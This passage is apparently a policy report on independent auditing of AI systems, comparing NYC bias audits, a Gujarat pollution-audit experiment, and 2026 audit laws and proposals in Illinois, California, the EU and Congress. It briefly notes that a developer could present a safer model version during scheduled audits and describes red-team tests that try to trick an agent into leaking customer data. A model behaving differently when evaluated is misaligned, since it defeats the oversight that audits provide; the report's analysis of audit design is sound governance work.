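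New York City requires audits but has no board to oversee the auditors. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

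The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool can't fail its audit. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's seller. But the city has no body that accredits auditors or inspects their work.

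In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for published audits much as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and one that considers its recruiters' opinions more important than the software's score may conclude that it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law, did not use such a tool, or decided that the tool was exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

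Nearly all the audits they found gave impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. This may be because the tools are fair, or because employers with worse results stopped using the tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*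 reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

The lack of a board does not explain all of this. The law had a vague scope, no pass mark and a maximum fine of $1,500 per violation. The city also relied on complaints, although people seldom know that software has rejected them. The clearest problem was missing audits, which leave a board that inspects auditors with nothing to inspect. Gujarat's new rules did not solve this problem, since about three in ten factories filed no report under either system.

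### Who should choose and pay AI auditors?

AI developers mostly choose their own outside evaluators, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many of these evaluators are small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

An evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill without taking its money, as METR did in its unpaid investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangements with its evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. Paying evaluators from a central fund would not remove this dependence if the company could still decide which evaluators get access.

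The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to address both problems. The clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards and oversee their firms. Developers who opted in would pay a fee to support the auditors, including new firms. The clearinghouse would then assign an auditor to each audit as a neutral intermediary.

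Random assignment and central payment were part of the package that worked in Gujarat, so the proposal has better evidence behind it than accreditation alone. But Gujarat's factories could not opt out of the new rules, whereas a developer that expected a harsh auditor could leave a voluntary scheme and stop paying its fee. The researchers in Gujarat also raised the money themselves, so the experiment did not test a fund that depends on the audited companies. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would be safer. If the scheme stays voluntary, large customers could keep developers in it by accepting only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned.

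Random assignment is also harder with few auditors. At least 34 audit firms were active in the Gujarat experiment each year. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a 2026 Chicago Tribune column, says that Illinois's new law relies on a profession that does not exist. A simple lottery might give a developer an auditor who lacks the skills or also works for its main competitor.

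The clearinghouse could instead draw the auditor's name from a short list of firms with the right skills and security clearance. A developer could object to a firm that had recently worked for a competitor, but not to one that had written harsh reports. The clearinghouse would record each objection and decide whether it was valid. A fixed term of two or three years would give the auditor time to learn how the developer works. If the developer could neither end the term early nor renew it, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer.

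The fee has to cover the work. If a developer bought a limited audit for $50,000, far below the cost Brundage and colleagues estimate, the board should ask which tests the auditor had left out. Otherwise, an official assignment could make a poor audit look respectable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of this kind of outcome, in which a badly designed system protects AI companies more than people.

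### How well would these lessons apply to AI?

| | US company accounts | Gujarat pollution audits | New York bias audits | Frontier AI audits today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the auditor check against? | Detailed accounting rules | Legal limits | A formula with no pass mark | Mostly the company's own claims |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company's directors | The factory, or a lottery in the experiment | The employer or the tool's seller | Usually the developer |
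| Who pays? | The company | The factory, or a central fund in the experiment | The employer or the tool's seller | The developer or the auditor's donors |
| Who checks the auditor? | The PCAOB | The regulator, with repeat readings in the experiment | No dedicated body | No dedicated body |

The Gujarat method should work best for questions about AI with measurable answers. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot refused 196 of 200 requests for attack software. A second team could send the same requests to the same version and score the answers the same way. If the second team counted only 160 refusals, the board would have good reason to suspect carelessness or dishonesty. The second team would need the same access as the first, so the developer would have to show its secrets to more people, but only for the audits the board picked.

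Red-teaming is harder to check this way. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures, so a large difference between their results was suspicious. A second red team may find more faults because it is more skilled or had a better idea. If auditors earned more for agreeing with the second team, they might also stick to obvious attacks that any team would try. An AI board could pay for accuracy on repeatable tests but should probably not do so on open-ended ones.

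Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls on those days, while the repeat checks were unannounced. An AI developer could similarly prepare a safer version of its model for a scheduled audit. The second team should therefore also test, without notice, the version customers are using that day.

The evidence from the PCAOB applies less directly to AI audits. Its inspectors can judge whether an auditor had enough evidence for a revenue figure partly because FASB's rules define what the figure should include. AI has no settled rules on how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. If one auditor considers a 2% failure rate safe enough and another does not, an inspector has no agreed rule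 for deciding between them.

But many of the PCAOB's methods do not depend on such a rule. Inspectors could read an AI auditor's working papers and check whether the auditor ran the tests described in the report, saw the documents it cites and included the unfavourable results. If the papers contained trade secrets, inspectors could read them at the developer's offices. These checks would catch an auditor who hid a failed test, even though the board could not yet say how many failures were too many.

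Someone also has to act on an honest audit. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's water and electricity, and had done this to about 10% of the factories in the year before the experiment. It kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, and those factories also cut their pollution the most. An AI developer that receives an honest but damaging audit has much less reason to change if no customer, court or regulator will act on it.

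## What have lawmakers required so far?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California has two new laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one, and Virginia has only commissioned a study. The European Union has a voluntary code under which developers of the most advanced models should bring in outside evaluators. None of these measures sets up an audit standards board. California came closest, but legislators took the planned commission out of the bill sixteen days before the governor signed it.

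| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an outside audit compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | Expected of companies that sign the code, with exceptions |
| Who sets audit standards? | No body named | An agency identifies existing standards and can add rules on auditors' conduct | Not decided | Mainly the code itself |
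| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | A state agency | Under study | The developer, using the code's criteria |
| What can auditors see? | All "materials reasonably necessary" | Whatever the company agrees to show | Not covered | "Adequate" access |
| How does the law protect secrets? | On-site review, confidentiality terms and redaction | Redaction, but no express duty of confidentiality | Not covered | Evaluators' agreements, and a duty on officials |

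### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually known as SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). California and New York already had transparency and reporting rules for large developers, but SB 315's yearly audit requirement was new, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

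The audit applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each company must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it tests for catastrophic risks and protects unreleased models from theft. It must also hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with these rules and with its own framework.

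Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with cyberattacks before releasing it. The auditor must check whether the developer ran the tests and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. But the law does not require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the tests were hard enough, so a developer that promises little could get a clean report.

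The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. But the developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's site, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose confidentiality terms.

Two details could weaken this right of access. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but a developer might argue that it doesn't cover interviews with engineers or time to run the model. The law also sets no limit on how strict the security measures can be. If they barred an auditor from taking notes, the auditor would find it hard to write the detailed report that the law requires.

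That report has to describe any important departures from the rules, the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It also has to describe and justify the redactions in the published version.

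However, the developer makes the redactions and writes the summary itself, and the law names no one to review its decisions. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy, and they are not entitled to an unredacted one even if they request it. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, regulators receive the complete report. The Illinois General Assembly did exempt unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

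The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years. The auditor does not have to keep its working papers, and the developer may forbid the auditor from keeping the developer's material. Without those papers, an oversight board would have trouble inspecting the audit later.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules.

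### An audit without an audit standard

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence, including access to experts in frontier AI safety. It does not identify those standards or who should write them.

In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" has a settled meaning. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes these standards for audits of private companies. They cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and supervise staff, but not how many of a developer's cyberattack tests an auditor should repeat, or on which version of the model. Standards made for AI, such as ISO/IEC 42006 and AEF-1, are too new to count as generally accepted.

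Suppose two developers each claim to have tested all their models. One auditor reads the developer's log and finds an entry for every model. The other reruns a sample of the tests on the versions that customers use. Both auditors report that the developer "substantially complied", and both can plausibly claim to have followed best practice. To see that the second audit was much stronger, a customer would have to compare the reports' methods sections, parts of which the developers may have redacted.

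The Illinois agency has no stated duty to write audit standards or approve auditors, though from 2029 it must report to the legislature every year and can recommend changes to the law. A court might have to decide what the phrase requires if the Attorney General sued a developer over a superficial audit. Otherwise the first few auditors and their clients will largely determine what becomes generally accepted, possibly with help from the standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning.

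### How California's commission disappeared

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in February 2025, private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations would have certified AI systems. Certification might have protected developers in lawsuits over harm that their models caused, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This would have given developers a strong reason to be assessed, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

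By January 2026, the bill had changed to one that would create a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The analysis lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the form the proposed commission had taken by the summer. It would have had seven members: one from a larger AI business, one from a smaller one, an academic, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the head of the state accountancy board, and the Attorney General. The commission would have written procedures for suspending auditors and two kinds of standards for auditors to apply. "Minimum compliance standards" would have covered whether an AI system met California law, and "advanced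 safety standards" whether it went well beyond that. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would have specialised in the advanced standards.

This was close to the board that Manheim and colleagues proposed. It gave AI businesses two of the seven seats, which settled a question the proposal had left open.

Among the bill's supporters, the Alliance for Secure AI argued, like Manheim and colleagues, that a standing body could keep standards up to date. It also complained that no reliable standards existed for who was qualified to test advanced AI. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked that the state would choose the outcomes it wanted and leave accredited experts to check whether AI systems achieved them.

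The California Chamber of Commerce replied that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and court review. TechNet, a trade association, warned that rules would vary from state to state, since Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar but not identical schemes.

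The objection about expertise was easier to meet, and the committee suggested adding staff or having working groups draft standards for the commission to approve. The objection about procedure was more serious because courts and other regulators might have come to rely on the commission's officially voluntary standards.

The amendments of 24 August removed the commission and the instruction to develop both kinds of standards. The next day, the Business Software Alliance (2026) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, welcoming these changes but opposing the rest of the bill. The alliance's members include Microsoft and OpenAI, although OpenAI had publicly supported the compulsory audit in Illinois.

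The alliance said it was premature to give auditors official status before the state had decided which uses of AI needed an audit. But in 2025 four other trade associations, including TechNet, had opposed an early version of AB 1405, arguing that AI auditing lacked common standards and a framework for professional conduct. Each argument is reasonable alone, but if California accepted both, it would not require audits until an auditing profession existed, and would not build that profession until audits were required.

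The Business Software Alliance also fairly criticized the final text for not requiring applicants for IVO status to have minimum experience, accreditation or an independent check of their methods. But the amendments that the alliance welcomed had just removed the standards the state could have used to judge those methods. The alliance prefers international standards from bodies such as ISO, which would avoid a patchwork of rules but might take years to cover frontier models.

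The Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What the California agency can still decide

The signed text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves the remaining work to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what auditors must submit to become IVOs, how it will judge them, and when it will suspend or remove them. It must also identify and consider existing standards, publish its own criteria, and review them regularly.

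The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups advise the agency on which standards to identify and on its criteria, and the agency reports their findings to the legislature. The law does not require the groups or the agency to write an audit standard.

The agency still has some indirect power over standards, because each applicant has to propose its own benchmarks and methods. If the agency refused every applicant that planned to assess frontier models by black-box testing alone, it would set a minimum level of access for IVOs without writing a standard on access. This power is limited because a developer can hire an auditor without IVO status, or no auditor at all.

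The law also keeps a small part of the original plan to help developers in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Ignoring such a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The Business Software Alliance objected that the law doesn't explain how a standard becomes "identified", and feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as a defence. That pressure might be useful if the audits were good, but a vague list of standards would also let a company present a weak audit as evidence that it took care.

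IVOs may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on any changes in their funding that affect their independence. They may redact these reports to protect trade secrets or security, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

SB 813 doesn't give IVOs a right to see anything, so their access depends on a contract with the developer. It also doesn't expressly require them to keep a developer's secrets. The closest provision requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding how to suspend or remove an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law a voluntary, flexible framework and the first of its kind in the country. It may work well for certifying auditors, but it mostly leaves them to decide what a good audit consists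 of.

### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405, which became law on the same day, is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An outside group that tests a model for dangerous abilities out of scientific interest would probably not have to register.

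To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, any certifications it holds and a description of its procedures, including the standards it applies. It may redact its own trade secrets from that description. Registration does not accredit the auditor. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

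The independence rules are more specific than those in SB 813. An auditor may not:

- take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair its objectivity;
- audit a system or process that it helped to design or run;
- assign someone who worked for the company on the matter under audit in the past 12 months;
- let anyone on the audit seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.

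An earlier version would also have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company. Under the final text, an auditor could finish an audit on Friday and discuss a job with the company on Monday. The prospect of that job could influence the audit even if nobody mentioned it until afterward.

The same revision removed the rule on confidentiality. The earlier version barred auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information without written permission, with exceptions that included subpoenas, official inquiries by regulators, consultation with another enrolled auditor, and peer review by bodies that check auditors' work. The final law has no express duty of confidentiality, although the four trade associations said in 2025 that an auditing profession needed one.

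Companies can largely make up for this with a contract, and trade secret law still applies. Licensed accountants also have their own confidentiality rules. The public may have lost more from the change. The old exceptions let auditors answer regulators and have peers check their work, which they sometimes need to do, and a contract drafted by the company might allow neither. The agency could probably restore a balanced rule, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards of professional conduct for auditors, a clearer power to write rules for them than any in SB 813.

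AB 1405 has much the same gap as the Illinois law on how to conduct the audit. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards", but only as far as appropriate ones are available. Accountants can instead rely on their profession's rules, including the AICPA's standards for giving an opinion on a client's claims. The law therefore gives accountants a particular standard-setter to rely on but leaves specialist AI firms to decide for themselves which standards count.

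One provision of AB 1405 would help with access by requiring the auditor's report to list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access. But the report goes to the audited company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years, which would let a future board check the work.

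### Virginia's study

Virginia also considered licensing auditors. According to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks the state's politics, HB 797 would originally have let a state technology agency license IVOs, with help from an Artificial Intelligence Safety Advisory Board.

The Virginia General Assembly turned the bill into a study. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) gave the commission until 1 November 2026 to report on whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible. The commission had to examine other states' approaches, what the framework would cost, and whether AI risks can be measured well enough for an assessment to be meaningful. If it favoured a framework, it also had to consider whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

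The Act does not mention access or trade secrets. It sensibly puts the question of what a competent assessment would measure before the question of licensing, since a licence is of little use until the first question is answered.

### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but lets them do the work internally. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice adds an expectation of outside evaluation. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has refused to.

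Signatories agree to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. It also doesn't need them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic in a field with few evaluators, but a company might qualify for it by offering terms too poor to attract anyone.

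The code itself requires evaluators to have expertise in the risk they are testing for, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets they see. Companies must give them adequate access, information and time. After a model's release, companies should also offer some evaluators free access to its most capable version and to a version with the fewest safeguards, including any written reasoning the models produce. These rules are more specific about models than the Illinois law, but they cover tests of a model rather than an audit of the whole company.

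The company sends the evaluators' reports to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. A restrictive agreement could therefore keep some findings from both the public and the AI Office.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. This duty does not apply when EU trade secret law allows disclosure, such as to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

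Article 78 less clearly covers a private evaluator that a developer hires under a voluntary code, so such evaluators still need a confidentiality agreement. When the Commission evaluates a model itself, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The duty of confidentiality covers these experts because they are applying the Act on the Commission's behalf.

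### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on AI audits. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set their qualifications and standards of practice, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large developers would hire an IVO twice a year and show it unredacted records. Of these measures, the draft comes closest to creating a national audit standards board, though inside the government. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some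 in the industry objected to the draft's audits and data-sharing requirements.

In July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It provides for two kinds of outside audit.

| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers? | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
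| What is the question? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Do the framework and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| How often? | Every year | At least every six months |
| Does the auditor need a licence? | No | Yes, from the Commerce Department |
| Who sets the audit standard? | No body named | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| What can the auditor see? | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same |
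| Who can review redactions? | No review procedure | A senior Commerce Department official |

The bill's compliance audit copies much of the Illinois law. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing approaches" and best practices, but the bill, like the Illinois law, names nobody to write them. Its wording on access is better because it expressly includes staff and systems. Its wording on redaction is confusing because one clause has the developer send the government a redacted copy of the report, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

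For the IVO assessments, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Each licence applicant would propose its own methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only if every part of its plan was adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete. This is a practical way to deal with outdated standards, because the government could withdraw approval from an old method without first designing a new one.

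Fathom, which also backed California's bill, supports this approach. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that a competitive market of verifiers will work better than fixed rules, provided the verifiers are accountable for what happens in practice. As with California's first version, developers could pick the most lenient verifier. The main safeguard is that an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so a careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence.

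The secrecy rules for IVOs are the most balanced in any of these texts. A developer may impose only security measures that are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO must describe any important limit on its access. It sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't press for changes before officials see the findings. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, whether or not the developer has broken a law.

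The developer then publishes a redacted version within 30 days. The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary has 30 days to decide the challenge and can read the full report in private if necessary. The IVO cannot start this process, although it knows better than these officials what the developer has cut. The reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would depend on officials to challenge redactions.

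LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. If a federal law like this passes, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of compliance with SB 315, as long as the federal audit rules are at least as strict.

Anthropic has made two proposals. Under the policy framework it released in June 2026, evaluators would see an unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review that also judged the redactions. They could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as a model's size or design, but could otherwise publish freely, including about how the developer had treated them. Anthropic also asked the government to explore licensing evaluators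 and to publish standards for them.

The bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. No official would therefore have to approve an evaluator's methods before a developer hired it. The article also reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress. The bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will rewrite that part.

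## Who should control the board?

The American laws of 2026 do not assign anyone to write audit standards for frontier AI, so the first organisation to produce usable ones could end up setting the rules. Developers could write the standards themselves or leave the work to accountants and international standards bodies. A government could also write them, or approve standards written by an independent nonprofit.

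### The companies' own plan

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, and the federal government would supervise it.

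By September the plan no longer included a federal supervisor. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. According to 李, a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not seem to have publicly announced a launch since.

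Besides its work on pre-release tests and incident reports, SAFA would turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, decide which models need evaluation, and set the qualifications for outside auditors. The qualifications could matter most for audits, because developers would probably hire only auditors that SAFA had certified. The reported plans do not cover what those auditors could see or publish.

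The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). 李 lists other people under discussion, some of whom the companies had not yet contacted. They include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, the head of METR, as a possible scientific adviser. Barnes knows the field well, but SAFA might have to certify METR, so as an adviser she would need to stay out of decisions on auditors' qualifications.

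The three companies already belong to an industry body for AI safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. One person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution that may not solve the problem.

### How FINRA is supervised

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how the SEC, the US stock market regulator, supervises FINRA, whose rules bind brokerage firms with the force of law. The SEC approves FINRA's new rules and can add to or delete existing ones. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's governing board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry.

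SAFA would copy FINRA's industry funding and technical staff, but not the SEC supervision that makes FINRA more than a trade association. If brokers persuaded FINRA to relax a rule on telling customers about fees, the SEC could reject the change. Under the plan as reported, nobody outside SAFA could stop its members from relaxing a rule on what auditors may see.

Supervision also affects how fast the rules change. Thomas, who proposed a supervised self-regulator for AI in April 2026, argues that such a body will tend to write one adequate set of rules and then stop. He would let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response is inadequate. SAFA could start quickly without a supervisor, but it would have less reason to keep updating its rules.

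Antitrust law may cause another difficulty. Competitors that agree on when a model is ready for sale could be sued, so their lawyers might prefer vague standards. Thomas wants Congress to create an exception so that developers can coordinate on safety.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Developers of frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

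1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

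This is a sensible structure, close to what Schuett recommended for internal audit. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while White House adviser David Sacks credited the companies with accepting responsibility for safety.

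Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap is real. One developer could hire the consultants who designed its controls, give them two weeks and show them a few policies. Another could give an unconnected team six months and access to its training records. Both could say they had kept their promise. The outside auditor also reports to the directors' committee, so the public may never learn which kind of audit took place.

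The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. SAFA's certification scheme could supply the missing definition of an auditor, and the accord might then bring Meta and xAI under that scheme. But then companies that promised to hire an independent auditor would also decide who counts as one.

### Accountants and international standards bodies

Private organisations have written audit standards for decades, and some are extending them to AI. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, has launched a joint offering with AIUC, a start-up that writes standards and arranges insurance for AI agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, with AIUC-1 certification, for which testers examine an AI agent's behaviour every quarter.

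Suppose a bank wants to buy an agent that answers customers' emails. The accountant could check that only authorised staff can change the agent's instructions, and the testers could try to trick it into revealing another customer's balance. Neither check replaces the other. Because the product changes, quarterly tests suit it better than annual ones. SOC 2 reports usually go to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so companies are used to telling customers more than they publish. But a bank buying an agent does not ask how the developer trained the underlying model, or what the developer's most capable unreleased model can do.

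A certification body that confirms a company manages AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001 must meet ISO/IEC 42006, and a national accreditation service can check that it does. In the UK, that service is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which is developing accreditation for these bodies.

This chain already includes a body that audits the auditors, and national standards bodies vote on ISO's standards, so no single developer controls them. The main weakness is that ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so a certification body can confirm that a developer has a procedure for assessing the risk of cyberattacks without checking whether its chatbot would help with one. Other groups are trying to make such standards more specific. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, an initiative called Appia will turn international standards into practical criteria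 that third parties can check.

None of these private organisations can force a company to show an auditor anything. A company that dislikes the terms can go without the certificate, unless its customers require one.

### The "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit board like the PCAOB. It could accredit auditors, inspect their work, fine them, revoke their accreditation and refer serious cases to the authorities. A government would give final approval to the board's standards. To attract good staff, the board could pay more than government salaries.

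The proposal guards against capture by auditors as well as by developers. An audit firm may favour rules that make audits longer and more expensive, or that keep new firms out. Brundage and colleagues therefore want significant representation on the board from outside both industries. Some contributors work for organisations that such a board would oversee, including METR and Apollo Research, and they deserve credit for raising the problem.

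They also worry about capture by a single government. They suggest that several governments endorse the standards and share the power to appoint and remove board members, and that the board's funding come from diverse sources. This would make it harder for one administration to replace nearly the whole board, as the SEC has done at the PCAOB. However, Congress might refuse to let foreign governments choose people with authority over American companies. The board could avoid this objection by letting each country approve the standards that apply there.

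The greatest obstacle to an oversight body with enforcement powers is time. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that creating one may take a while because the necessary laws are hard to pass. California's legislators removed a similar commission from a bill, SB 813. Until a law passes, the paper's proposal depends on pressure from customers, investors and insurers.

### Government-led standards in the UK

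The UK technology department's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies that provide AI assurance, a broad term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. These companies contributed about £1 billion to the UK economy in 2024. Relatively few of them are independent firms that specialise in checking other companies' systems.
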